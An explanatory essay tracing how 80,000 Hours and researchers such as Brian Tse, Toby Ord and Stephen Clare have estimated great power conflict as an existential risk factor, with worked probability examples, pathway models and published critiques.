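# 80,000 Hours on great power conflict as an existential risk factor

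## Separate rankings and the idea of a risk factor, 2016 to 2020

80,000 Hours is a non-profit that offers research and advice to people who want to spend their careers on what it calls the world's most pressing problems. It publishes a ranked list of those problems and, for each main entry, a problem profile that assesses the problem and advises readers on careers that address it. One profile covers war between great powers, the states whose foreign policy strongly shapes world affairs. Such a war could kill billions of people. It could also make other dangers on the list worse, including engineered pandemics and advanced AI, and that effect is hard to show in a list that ranks each danger separately.

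Risks from advanced AI and catastrophic pandemics have been top issues for 80,000 Hours since 2016. In those years the AI profile focused mainly on the risk that powerful AI might develop goals at odds with human interests, according to 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025). Great power conflict was not a top issue then. *Best problems to work on?*, an early blog post that charted the list's scores, mentions "peace" only as a possible addition. In 2020 *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* listed seven recommended problems, none of which was great power conflict: AI, global catastrophic biological risks, nuclear security, extreme climate change, global priorities research, building the effective altruism movement, and better institutional decision-making. In June of that year 80,000 Hours included great power conflict among issues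 that might be as pressing as the top ones but that it had not studied enough to judge. According to EA Forum's *Great power conflict*, 80,000 Hours still labelled it a "potential highest priority area" in 2022. The current list includes it, below AI risks and pandemics.

### How the ranking works

In *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours describes how it began with global poverty, moved on to factory farming, and then turned to future generations. It argues for the last step by comparing a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second is about 1% worse for people alive today, but vastly worse if future generations count, because none of them would exist.

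An existential catastrophe is an event that causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. Examples other than extinction include a permanent dystopia and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe within a stated period, usually the next hundred years.

To compare problems, 80,000 Hours applies three tests. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how little money and labour the problem already receives. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which Robert Wiblin first published in April 2016, defines them so that they multiply into the quantity a career-changer wants to know:

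good done per extra person = (good done ÷ fraction solved) × (fraction solved ÷ proportional rise in effort) × (proportional rise in effort ÷ extra person)

The three brackets are scale, solvability and neglectedness, and the intermediate terms cancel. Because problems differ by factors of thousands, 80,000 Hours uses logarithmic scores, which it can add instead of multiplying. Two points stand for a factor of ten, so six points stand for a factor of a thousand. A problem scores 16 for scale if solving it would cut the risk of extinction by 10%, and 14 if it would cut it by 1%. Neglectedness runs from 12, for annual spending of $100,000 or less, down to 0 at $100 billion. Solvability runs from 8, where doubling the effort would solve the whole problem, down to 0, where it would solve a ten-thousandth of it. A total of 28 means very roughly that one extra person lowers existential risk by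 0.001%. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports that on the 2016 scored list of ten areas, AI came out over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries.

The method scores one problem at a time, and its scoring table has no column for the benefits that progress on one problem brings to others. 80,000 Hours writes that scale should "ideally" include these benefits, and its *How to choose which world problem to focus on* tells readers to consider them, but their weight depends on whoever does the scoring. A problem's score also depends on how broadly it is defined. Malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an unusually promising part of it, and a motivated scorer can raise or lower a problem's standing by redrawing its boundaries. Peace between great powers is about as broad as a problem can be, and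 much of its value would be counted under other problems.

### War as a risk factor

In *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, a 2018 talk in London, Brian Tse borrowed the idea of a risk factor from public health. Tobacco is a major cause of death because it raises the rate of lung cancer and several other diseases, and epidemiologists call it a risk factor for them. Tse argued that war between great powers is likewise a risk factor for a range of extinction scenarios. A risk factor, in this sense, raises the probability of existential catastrophe by making other dangers worse.

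Tse distinguished direct from indirect risk. Direct risk is the chance that a war itself causes an existential catastrophe, for instance through a nuclear winter and mass starvation. Indirect risk is the chance that a war leads to one by worsening some other danger, and Tse's main example was AI. Wars speed up technological development and make governments more willing to take risks to be first. India, for example, developed nuclear weapons after its 1962 war with China. States that competed over advanced AI in the same way might sacrifice safety research. This could happen without any fighting, and Tse agreed with a questioner that most of the danger may lie in rivalry and escalation, even when relations look good on the surface. He also said that new technology can raise the chance of war. If India or China altered the climate on its own by geoengineering, the other might treat that as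 a hostile act.

What Tse's comparison lacked was a number. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and adviser to 80,000 Hours, supplied one in *The Precipice*, his book of March 2020 on existential risk. He explained it that month in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. People usually divide existential risk by its source, with asteroids in one silo and pandemics in another. Ord proposed a question that cuts across the silos: if somebody could press a button and rule out any war between great powers for a century, how much lower would total existential risk be? His answer was about a tenth. Since he puts the total at one in six, the button would remove

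1/6 × 1/10 = 1/60, or about 1.7 percentage points.

The book's more cautious figure, "more than a percentage point", is still well above Ord's estimate for all natural risks combined, including asteroids and supervolcanoes.

Ord's button removes the threat of war as well as the fighting. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the reduction comes from removing "the current levels of threat of great power war", because states would then cooperate more and build fewer weapons. They would do so even in a century that was going to stay peaceful anyway. His figure of a tenth therefore includes the harm done by international tension, a shared worry among states that war between them may be near.

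Most of the tenth, which is 1.7 percentage points, must also be indirect. Ord gives nuclear war only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. Even if every nuclear war in that estimate were between great powers, the direct share would be 0.1 of the 1.7 points, or 6%. The rest has to come from the effects of war and rivalry on other dangers, especially the large ones. Arden Koehler said in the interview that how much a risk factor matters depends on the size of the risks it increases. Raising Ord's figures for AI (1 in 10) and engineered pandemics (1 in 30) by a tenth would add 1.3 points, while doubling his figure for nuclear war would add 0.1. This conclusion depends on Ord's low estimate for nuclear war. Tse cited academics at an Oxford conference who put the risk of extinction from nuclear war this century at 1%, ten times as high, and on their view the direct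 route would deserve far more of the attention.

None of these numbers comes from a calculation. *A critique of The Precipice*, written by four readers for a contest in criticising influential texts, describes Ord's estimates as plausibility judgements informed by his general knowledge and by experts. It adds that the events in question have never happened, so forecasters get no feedback. The one-tenth figure is even more open to this complaint because it is a judgement about how much many other judgements would change. In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, Stephen Clare later tried to trace the separate causal routes.

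### Adding risks together

If war can raise several risks at once, readers may wonder whether Ord's separate estimates can be added. His figures of 10% for AI, 3.33% for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for nuclear war sum to 13.4%, but this total counts twice the futures in which two of the catastrophes would have struck. Multiplying the chances of escaping each one avoids this double counting. If the risks are independent, humanity escapes all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9667 × 0.999 = 0.869, so the combined risk is 13.1%.

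The error from simple addition is about a third of a percentage point. Addition also gives a slightly high total for Ord's longer table, which includes 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers, 1 in 50 for other known ones, 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. With these included, the sum is 19.0%, compared with 17.8% if the risks are independent and Ord's rounded total of one in six, or 16.7%. He says that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, so the figure for AI alone might be anything from 3% to 30%, a range much larger than the error from simple addition.

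It would matter if the risks were large. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) describes two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% does more for overall survival than raising the 40% to 80%, because 0.09 × 0.40 is greater than 0.04 × 0.80. The study's 2,072 participants divided imaginary budgets among such risks and gave too little to the ones humanity was least likely to survive. But Elga has agreed that the effect is modest once the chance of surviving each risk exceeds 90%, and notes that Ord makes a similar observation about small risks in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. Ord was sceptical of stories about double catastrophes for the same reason. Two independent events with a 1 in 100 chance each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of both happening, and he told Wiblin and colleagues that such arguments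 need some correlation between the events.

War between great powers could create such a correlation. Suppose two dangers, A and B, each have a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if the great powers stay at peace and a 4% chance if they fight. The chance of war is one in three. Within each of these two cases, A and B are independent, and war can cause an existential catastrophe only through them.

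| | Danger A | Danger B | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace (two chances in three) | 1% | 1% | 1.99% |
| War (one chance in three) | 4% | 4% | 7.84% |
| Overall | 2% | 2% | 3.94% |

The bottom row is a weighted average of the other two. For danger A, it is two-thirds of 1% plus one-third of 4%, which makes 2%. Adding the two overall figures gives a total of 4%, and treating the dangers as independent gives 3.96%. The true total is 3.94%, so ignoring the common cause barely changes the estimate.

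Without the possibility of war, the total falls to 1.99%, so war accounts for 1.95 points. Those points are already included in the two figures of 2%. Listing war as a third risk of 1.95% and adding up the column would double-count them and give a total of 5.95%, about one and a half times the correct figure. Adding Ord's 1.7 points for great power war to his figures for AI and pandemics would be the same mistake.

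The 1.95 points still matter to somebody choosing what to work on. Abolishing danger A would lower the total from 3.94% to 2%, a reduction of 1.94 points. Preventing war would lower the total by about as much as abolishing either danger, but a list of only A and B doesn't show this.

These gains also depend on what else happens. Once war has been prevented, abolishing danger A gains only 0.99 points, about half of what it gained before. If other people abolish A and B first, preventing war gains nothing. Ord acknowledged in the interview that risk factors "don't have to add to one", and that after one button has been pressed, a second will not reduce risk by the amount on its label. In the example, the separate gains from removing A, B and war sum to 5.83 points, more than the total risk of 3.94.

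That complicates a rule of thumb in *The Precipice*. When nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce, Ord would give each one resources "in proportion to its contribution to total risk", as quoted in *A critique of The Precipice*. The rule makes sense when risks are clearly separate, but a risk factor's contribution overlaps with those of other risks, so the proportions depend on how one categorises them. The boundaries of AI risk are especially unclear. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* could not establish whether Ord's 1 in 10 for "unaligned" AI covers systems that faithfully serve a power-hungry ruler, or systems that upset the nuclear balance between states. Either could just as easily be counted under great power conflict.

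A problem that contributes a lot to risk does not necessarily rank high. On 80,000 Hours' scale test, reading its percentages as percentage points, Ord's figures would give AI 16, engineered pandemics about 15, great power war a little over 14 and nuclear war 12. Great power war would therefore score higher than nuclear security, which was on the 2020 list. But the other two tests, neglectedness and solvability, lower its overall rank. Governments, peace movements and academic disciplines already work on keeping the peace. Tse thought there were neglected niches in emerging technology and in research independent of governments, but was least certain about solvability. Ord had a related worry about his own concept of risk factors. Almost everything in politics affects the chance of war, so one person's contribution may be tiny, and people who learn to think in risk factors may drift into generic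 good works and away from neglected, specific dangers where they could have done more.

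## Tracing the paths from tension to catastrophe, 2021 to 2022

Stephen Clare tried to replace the single judgement behind Ord's one-tenth with a chain of smaller ones. His first attempt was the *Great power conflict report*, published in November 2021 by Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropic donors. Founders Pledge wanted to know how likely a great power war was, how it could lead to a global catastrophe, and what a donor could usefully fund. In February 2022, before he wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, Clare published an updated model in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*. He had no academic background in international relations, and prepared by reading several book-length literature reviews and talking to about 20 experts.

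Clare wanted specific mechanisms because no past war has come close to ending humanity. The Second World War killed about 75 million people, or 3% of the world's population, and neither world war shows up on a graph of world population. A war would have to be about 30 times worse than the Second World War to kill everybody. Clare considered three ways in which great power rivalry could lead to an existential catastrophe: tension could worsen other dangers without any fighting, a war could itself be catastrophic, or a war could leave the survivors open to a later disaster or to permanent rule by the winner. He gave each step a probability and combined them in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool that calculates with ranges instead of single numbers.

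### Tension without a war

The Cold War is Clare's main example of harm without direct fighting. The United States built the first nuclear weapons during the Second World War, but they spread to other countries, and onto submarines and intercontinental missiles, afterwards, while the superpowers feared war with each other.

Tension could do similar harm this century. Clare agreed with Ord that hostile governments cooperate less, and with Tse that they take bigger risks on new technology. The United States and Russia, for instance, reportedly delayed a strong treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. Once a new weapon exists, someone may also use it by accident.

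But tension could also lower the risk. In a divided world, governments are less likely to all make the same mistake. Clare thought that Covid-19 could have been even worse if every country had adopted policies like those of the United States. Frightened states may also develop defensive technology, which helps against accidents as well as attacks. Tension would make the world safer if these defences prevented more disasters than the new weapons caused.

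Clare was so unsure of the net effect that he left this path out of the calculation. That is a serious gap, because harm without war is the core of the claim that great power conflict is a risk factor, and Ord's one-tenth includes it. Even if tension accounted for only a twentieth of Ord's 10% risk from AI, it would add half a percentage point, about as much as war adds in the worked example below.

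Founders Pledge's 2021 report listed five pathways from tension to catastrophe: failed cooperation, technological disaster, nuclear war, totalitarian lock-in, and war followed by other disasters. Founders Pledge attributed most of the risk to failed cooperation and emerging technology, so it encouraged donors to fund research and diplomacy on new technologies. It also favoured unofficial talks between scientists or businesspeople from rival countries, which can continue when official channels break down. Its later study, *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, examined seven effects of technological rivalry that could make war or accidents more likely, or spread dangerous technologies. Founders Pledge concluded that fiercer competition probably raises risk through most of these effects, but was unsure how large they are and, in some cases, whether they are harmful.

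### War with existing and future weapons

For a nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, states must first use the weapons, which they have been very reluctant to do since 1945. The explosions must then cause a nuclear winter severe enough to kill everybody or end civilisation for good. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez had estimated an 11% chance that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would trigger a severe nuclear winter, if the main climate research is right. Because that research is controversial, Clare preferred an estimate of about 5%.

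Clare was much more worried about weapons that do not exist yet. The historian Ian Morris guesses that the war-making capacity of Western nations, which depends on the size of their armies and the range, force and speed of their weapons, grew fifty-fold between 1900 and 2000. Even if his figure is five times too high, capacity grew tenfold. Another such jump would require weapons at least ten times as destructive as hydrogen bombs. Clare found such weapons hard to imagine, but thought that a researcher in the 1930s would have had the same trouble with nuclear weapons. The United States, China and Russia together spend about $100 billion a year on defence research and development.

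The technology path has three steps, and Clare estimated them separately for a century with a great power war and a century without one:

| | No great power war | Great power war |
|---|---|---|
| States invent a transformative weapon | over 50% | over 50% |
| They deploy it, if they have invented it | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| It causes an existential catastrophe, if they deploy it | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

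Governments have no obvious reason to use a weapon that would kill their own people too, but war makes them more likely to do so. An army that fears defeat may use a weapon it knows is risky, and a weapon may behave differently in battle than in tests. War also makes using the weapon more dangerous, because armies would probably use it on a larger scale.

A worked example shows how the steps combine. Apart from the 35% chance of war, which is Clare's estimate for the period to 2100, the values are illustrative choices from within his ranges. Suppose that the chance of invention is 60%, the chance of deployment is 15% without a war and 50% with one, and the chance that deployment is catastrophic is 2% without a war and 5% with one. Then:

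- risk without a war = 0.60 × 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.18%
- risk with a war = 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.05 = 1.5%
- total risk = (0.65 × 0.18%) + (0.35 × 1.5%) = 0.64%

In a world certain to avoid war, the risk would still be 0.18%. War therefore accounts for about 0.46 percentage points of the 0.64%.

Other values from the same ranges give totals from 0.03%, with the lowest values, to 5.4%, with the highest. Most of this spread comes from the last step, which has no historical examples. The midpoint of each deployment and catastrophe range gives a total of 1.85%, of which war accounts for 1.06 percentage points. Clare did not think his probabilities were robust, and expected further research to change some of them by a factor of ten.

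The answer also depends on what counts as a war. In 2021, Founders Pledge put the chance of a major war in the next 100 years at about one in three, and described such a war as one at least on the scale of the Second World War. It weighed three models: one used the historical rate of about two major wars per century, another treated the size of each war as a random draw from a distribution with a very long tail, and the last assumed that war had become less likely after 1945. In 2022, Clare put the chance of any "serious, direct conflict" between great powers at almost the same level, 35%, but gave only a 10% chance to a war deadlier than the Second World War. A limited clash at sea would hardly push states to deploy an untested superweapon half the time. If only the larger kind of war has that effect, war's contribution in the worked example falls from 0.46 points to 0.13.

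### After a war

A war could also do lasting damage through its outcome. The winners of major wars have often shaped the world that followed, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council were all on the winning side in 1945. Clare considered value lock-in, in which one set of values or rulers becomes permanently entrenched. Better surveillance could help a victorious state find and crush dissent. Longer-lived leaders, or AI rulers that do not die, could help it avoid the succession struggles that have weakened past dictatorships.

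He gave a 1% chance that a war would lead to a global totalitarian takeover, and a 1% chance that such a regime would be permanent enough to count as an existential catastrophe. A war would therefore have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this way. The second figure is low because such permanence would mean no variation in values anywhere and no hope of any emerging later.

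The possibility of lock-in means that trying to prevent war could make the long-term future worse. If a great power whose leaders care about future generations cuts its military budget to calm its rivals, war becomes less likely, but a worse government is more likely to win if war comes anyway. Clare gave the example of the period before the Second World War. If the rise of fascism was inevitable, British and American rearmament may have been good for the long term even if it made war more likely. This problem hardly affects his results when the chance of lock-in is 1 in 10,000, but it would if lock-in were much more likely.

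Clare also estimated that a war would carry a risk of about 1 in 10,000 from a second disaster striking the weakened world. He thought that few wars would be large enough to leave humanity extremely vulnerable without killing everyone, and that most survivors would recover fairly quickly.

### What the total measures

Clare's overall estimate was a 1 to 2% existential risk before 2100, with over 99% of it from future technology. That leaves at most 0.02 percentage points for everything else in the model. After allowing for the 35% chance of war, lock-in and second disasters account for about 0.007 points. Nuclear war between great powers therefore contributes at most about 0.013 points, or 1 in 8,000. Ord estimated the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000.

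The 99% is a share of what Clare calculated, which did not include the effect of tension, so it is no reason to think that tension matters less than new weapons.

Clare remarked that his total "lines up nicely" with Ord's figure of about 1.7 points, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks. Ord's figure includes harm from tension, which Clare left out. Clare's includes technological disasters in a century without a great power war, which preventing war would not avert. He describes the 1 to 2% in one place as the risk "due to Great Power war" and in another as the total for all the risks he discusses, which would be larger. The two estimates were also not fully independent, at least at first, because Founders Pledge had calibrated the 2021 model against the few existing estimates of long-term risk from great power conflict.

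### Criticisms and replies

Several of the academics whom Clare consulted "kind of hated" the model. They objected that it lacked feedback loops, such as a new weapon raising or lowering the tension between states. Clare agreed. To see what such a loop might do in the worked example, suppose that the chance of war is 45% if states invent the weapon and 20% if they do not. The overall chance of war is still 35%, but the total risk rises from 0.64% to 0.77%, because war is now more likely in futures where the weapon exists.

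The experts also pointed to missing actors. A rogue state might build its own weapons of mass destruction, and a regional quarrel can draw in the great powers, as happened in the Balkans before the First World War. Clare replied that he had left out smaller states mainly for practical reasons, and that he thought most of the risk came from direct dealings between great powers. Stefan Schubert questioned this in the comments on *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, using Clare's result. If nearly all the risk comes from future technology, the countries that matter are those most likely to develop it, which might include Britain, France and Israel. Russia, which Clare had included largely for its nuclear arsenal, might matter less.

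Another reader, weeatquince, challenged the assumption that states would avoid weapons capable of killing everybody. A government might want such a weapon as a deterrent, and the easiest way to make the threat believable is to build a system that would carry it out. The reader also suggested that a war could interrupt geoengineering that the world depended on, a danger the model omits.

The most detailed dispute was about recovery. To support his low figure for a second disaster, Clare had cited a 2020 study of civilisational collapse by Rodriguez. One of its cases is a catastrophe that kills 99.99% of people and leaves 800,000 survivors. If the survivors live in groups whose fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is the chance for one group raised to the power of the number of groups. For 80 groups that each have a 90% chance of dying out, this is 0.9 to the power of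 80, or about 1 in 4,600. For 800 groups with a 99% chance each, it is about 1 in 3,100. Clare took this to mean that extinction was very unlikely even after an enormous war.

A commenter, MichaelA, replied that this misrepresented the study. Rodriguez had asked only whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction, within about a generation. She had expressly set aside the possibilities of a second catastrophe, centuries of stagnation, and an unrecoverable dystopia. Clare, however, had used her figures to support a claim about second disasters. Her figures also covered only extinction, while his subject was existential catastrophe more broadly. Clare accepted the criticism and said he would edit the post.

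He still thought the danger small, because the period of vulnerability would probably last about a century instead of thousands of years. Europe had recovered within a few years of the Second World War, and a study of Vietnam found no economic difference between heavily bombed areas and others 27 years after the war. MichaelA answered that the shorter period is little reassurance if this century is unusually important. Survivors might have to make decisions about dangerous technology while their institutions were still in disarray, or might rebuild their economies without recovering their political and moral progress.

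Clare conceded that he had unknowingly assumed the critical period would pause while civilisation recovered, and called the assumption "pretty questionable". He did not give a new estimate in the exchange. If the risk from this path were 1 in 100 given a war, instead of 1 in 10,000, it would add 0.35 points, and future technology would no longer account for nearly all of the total.

### Can the risk of war be separated from the weapons?

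Clare had also used the statistics of past wars to estimate the chance of an extinction-level war this century at just under 1%. Clare and Martin (2022) re-examined that estimate in *How bad could a war get?*. The estimate assumes that a war breaks out about every two years and that battle deaths follow a power law, in which each doubling of the death toll makes a war of that size less likely by a fixed factor. That factor averages about three in the studies Rani Martin reviewed. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller's version implies a 3 in 10,000 chance that any given war kills eight billion people, or about a 1.2% chance of such a war by 2100.

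Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours objected that a war would be unlikely to continue once it had killed 90% of the population. Clare and Martin agreed that some scepticism was justified. Only two of the studies had tested other curves, and both found that some fitted the data equally well. But Clare and Martin saw no strong technological reason why a war would have to stop short of extinction, given what biological weapons and military AI might do. The statistical estimate therefore depends on the same unknown weapons as the pathway model.

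In the comments, Koehler explained that 80,000 Hours' separate profiles on AI, biological weapons and nuclear weapons had prompted a narrower question about how much existential risk from conflict remains once those are set aside. Koehler added that AI used as a weapon should perhaps count under great power conflict, since the AI profile said little about it. Clare replied that the risks would be hard to separate, because better relations between the United States and China would make both conventional war and war with such weapons less likely. If the future weapons in his own model are mostly AI systems and engineered diseases, setting those and nuclear weapons aside removes almost all of the 1 to 2% risk.

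## The profiles on great power war and nuclear weapons, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 Clare turned his research into a problem profile for 80,000 Hours. He dropped the previous year's step-by-step model and made broader estimates of how likely a war is and how likely such a war is to ruin humanity's future. 80,000 Hours has since revised the profile, mainly to say more about AI, but has kept his figures.

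Clare again argues that international tension is a risk factor even if no war follows. During the Cold War, the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986, and the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing the treaty against them. In 2022, China left climate talks with the United States to protest American diplomacy over Taiwan. But Clare doesn't estimate how much tension alone adds to the risk, and his figures cover only the effects of war itself.

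### The chance of war

Clare puts the chance of a great power war before 2050 at about 30%. A conflict counts if it kills at least 1,000 people in battle within a year and has at least one of the United States, China, Russia and India on each side. The 30% therefore includes wars smaller than a world war, such as a border war between China and India that killed that many people.

He starts from the historical base rate of about two wars per century, which Founders Pledge had also used. If every year carries an independent 2% risk, then:

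- chance of at least one war in the 77 years to 2100 = 1 − 0.98^77 = 79%
- chance of at least one war in the 27 years to 2050 = 1 − 0.98^27 = 42%

The wars behind this base rate were much larger than those Clare's forecast covers. The political scientist Jack Levy, one of his sources, counts only wars that involve at least two-thirds of the great powers and kill more than 1,000 soldiers per million people. Researchers also disagree about which wars to count. The seven studies that Levy compared average 1.5 wars per century, which would lower the chance of war by 2050 to 34%.

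The great powers have not fought each other directly on that scale since 1945. If the annual risk had stayed at 2%, the chance of 80 years without such a war would have been only 20%. Some researchers infer that major war has become less likely, and credit nuclear deterrence, democracy, trade or international institutions. Others, including Braumoeller, reply that a 20% chance is not low enough to rule out luck. The Cold War's many close calls support their argument. Clare leans towards thinking that the risk has declined, but finds it hard to give less than about 15% probability to the view that war is as likely as ever.

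How much the long peace changes a forecast depends on which annual risk is the alternative to 2%. Suppose someone initially considers annual risks of 2% and 0.5% equally likely. The long peace had a 20% chance of happening at 2% and a 67% chance at 0.5%, so the probability that the 2% rate is correct falls to 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.67) = 23%. The chance of war by 2050 is then (0.23 × 42%) + (0.77 × 12.7%), or about 19%. Clare made a similar adjustment in earlier work and got a 45% chance of a major war by 2100. He converts this to 22% by 2050, although a constant annual risk would give 19%.

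Fewer wars would not prove that the world is safer. If nuclear weapons make a great power war ten times rarer but ten times deadlier, the expected number of deaths stays the same. Clare thinks both factors could be about that size and does not know which is larger.

He also used forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions and gives more weight to forecasters with good records. Most of them have changed since 2023:

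| Event | Forecast in 2023 | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Third world war before 2050 | 20% | 22% (September 2026) |
| World war before 2151 | 52% | 60% (November 2025) |
| US–China war before 2035 | 17% | 10% (January 2025) |
| China–India war before 2035 | 19% | 15% (January 2025) |
| US–Russia war before 2050 | 20% | 10% (October 2025) |

The first row comes from Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, which requires over ten million deaths. The forecast changes over time and was 25% in June 2026. The later figures for China's possible wars with the United States and India appear beside Metaculus' *China-Russia war by 2035*, and the last row is from *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (Stevens, 2021). By November 2025, forecasters gave a US–China war before 2050 a 15% chance on a related question listed with *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?*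 (TomL, 2021).

If the three wars between pairs of states were independent, the 2023 forecasts would imply a 46% chance of at least one, and the later forecasts would imply 31%, close to Clare's 30%. But the wars are probably not independent, since international tension makes all of them more likely. This correlation would lower both totals.

Another of Clare's Metaculus sources has closed. In *When will be the next "Great Power" war?*, Barnett (2020) asked when any two of the ten biggest military spenders would be at war. The median forecast in March 2023 was 2048, but Metaculus resolved the question as 21 April 2024. Occupied territory and 250 casualties were enough to qualify, so the war between Russia and Ukraine would count once Ukraine's military spending reached the top ten. It would not count for Clare, because Ukraine is not one of his four great powers. The median forecast for a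 replacement question, which uses a different definition, is April 2045.

### Two routes to an estimate of extinction

Most wars stay small, but a few become enormous. The Correlates of War database, which begins in 1816, lists 95 wars between states. The median war caused 8,000 battle deaths, but the mean is 334,000 because the Second World War caused almost 17 million.

Clare's first route to an estimate extends this pattern to wars far larger than any in the data. It uses Braumoeller's power law, which gives each war a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing extinction. At the past rate, a century would bring about 50 wars:

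50 × 1/3,300 = 1.5%

The 1.5% estimate could be too low. Braumoeller counted only deaths in battle, and if one civilian dies for every soldier, four billion battle deaths would be enough for extinction. Historically, wars with ten times as many deaths were about three times rarer. On that pattern, lowering the threshold to four billion battle deaths raises the estimate to about 2.1%. The data also include 19th-century wars fought with cannons and horses.

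Clare nevertheless thinks 1.5% is too high. Like Koehler, he thinks leaders would have strong reasons to stop before everybody was dead. It is also hard to see how armies could organise killing on that scale with conventional weapons.

His second route adds up the risks from different weapons. 80,000 Hours had put the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons over the next century at about 0.01%. Clare guesses that half of this, 0.005%, would come through a major conflict. He then assigns the same 0.005% to each of four other sources: biological weapons, AI, future weapons that nobody can yet predict, and conventional war. Treating the five as mutually exclusive, so that at most one of them can happen, he adds them:

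5 × 0.005% = 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000

Assuming the five are mutually exclusive hardly matters with numbers this small. If they were independent, the total would be 0.024998%. The weak point is that four of the five figures are copied from the first. Clare says biological weapons might be more dangerous than nuclear ones, and his 2022 model attributed nearly all the risk to future technology, so equal shares are hard to defend.

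Clare uses the two routes to reach his final range for the chance of an extinction-level war this century, 0.025% to 1%. The lower end is the sum of the five sources. The upper end is his own judgement, somewhat below the power law's 1.5%.

He then doubles the range to 0.05–2% to allow for wars that leave survivors but still do lasting damage, through a collapse of civilisation or a change in which governments and values dominate. A war that kills 800 million people is probably about three times as likely as one that kills eight billion. Its long-term effects are much less certain, and some might be good, as the spread of democracy after 1945 was. Clare guesses that the higher likelihood and the less certain harm roughly cancel, which implies about a one in three chance that such a war does permanent harm.

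The upper end of that range is 40 times the lower, and the whole range covers direct risk only.

### Grilo's objection to the power law

Vasco Grilo challenged the first route in *Can a war cause human extinction?*, a late 2023 analysis of the same war data. A power law has no upper limit, but a war cannot kill more people than exist. The true curve must therefore fall faster at some point, and a power law without this steeper drop will exaggerate the chance of the largest wars. Grilo cites a study of solar storms in which a more flexible curve cut the estimated risk of an extreme storm by a factor of about a hundred.

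He took annual combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014 as a share of the world's population and kept the worst tenth of the years. He fitted 111 types of curve to these years' data and took the median result of the 100 that fitted best, assuming that combatants make up half of all war deaths. This gave an annual extinction risk of 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about 1 in 16 trillion. Clare's earlier estimate of 0.95% over 77 years works out at 1 in 8,000 per year, about two billion times higher.

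Almost all of the gap comes from the choice of curve. When Grilo fitted a power law to his own data, he got 0.0122% per year, compared with Clare's 0.0124%. The more flexible curve gave exactly zero. Over a hundred of the curves matched the data almost perfectly by his measure of fit, yet their estimates ranged from zero to 15.7% per year.

Aaron Clauset, who has studied the statistics of war for 20 years, told Grilo that this measure of fit is unreliable for data with a few enormous values. Chance affects the largest events most, so a sample from a true power law will often appear to bend downwards at the end. In his opinion "these calculations are fun, but they are not science", and nobody should trust them for the most extreme wars.

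The worst tenth of Grilo's 199 years is also a very small sample of about 20 years, 12 of which belong to the two world wars. Consecutive years of one war are not separate pieces of evidence. A reply to *Can a war cause human extinction?* argued that treating each war as a single event would be better, and that Grilo's method probably biased his estimate downwards. The reply also objected that a starting probability of 1 in 16 trillion would take an unreasonable amount of evidence to overturn. Grilo agreed that his figures could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and that new weapons could justify a much higher estimate. Clare suggested that nuclear weapons might already justify one.

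Grilo's objection weakens the upper end of Clare's range, since the 1% has little statistical support without the power law. The lower end depends instead on the 0.005% figure for nuclear weapons, which Clare copied to the other four sources.

### How the nuclear estimate changed

In an earlier version of its nuclear profile, 80,000 Hours wrote that the indirect existential risk from nuclear war seemed around ten times higher than the direct risk. With a direct risk of 0.01%, the total would be about 0.11%, close to Ord's 1 in 1,000. The 2024 version, *Nuclear weapons*, puts the total at 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, including indirect effects, which is the same figure Clare had used for direct risk alone.

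The direct risk is low because some people would survive even a war fought with very large arsenals. An 800-kiloton warhead kills nearly everybody within 2.5 kilometres, an area of about 20 square kilometres. The world's cities cover roughly 3.5 million square kilometres, so destroying them all would take 175,000 such warheads, with a combined yield of 140,000 megatons. The world's arsenals have never held more than about 15,800 megatons. A nuclear winter could kill billions through famine, but in most models some people in the southern hemisphere survive.

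Other published estimates are mostly higher. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that a nuclear catastrophe would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 was 0.07% among experienced forecasters and 0.55% among specialists. 80,000 Hours considers the tournament the most informative source but agrees with the participants who were more sceptical about nuclear winter.

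80,000 Hours now finds it unclear whether a nuclear war would raise or lower the danger from other sources. Survivors might be less able to resist a pandemic, and warlords might get hold of powerful weapons. But survivors might also be more careful, and slower technological progress could give them time to prepare for new dangers. A war could also weaken liberal democracies just before advanced AI locks in whichever values are dominant, but 80,000 Hours considers such a permanent lock-in very unlikely. It guesses that these indirect effects are no more likely than direct ones to end in an existential catastrophe.

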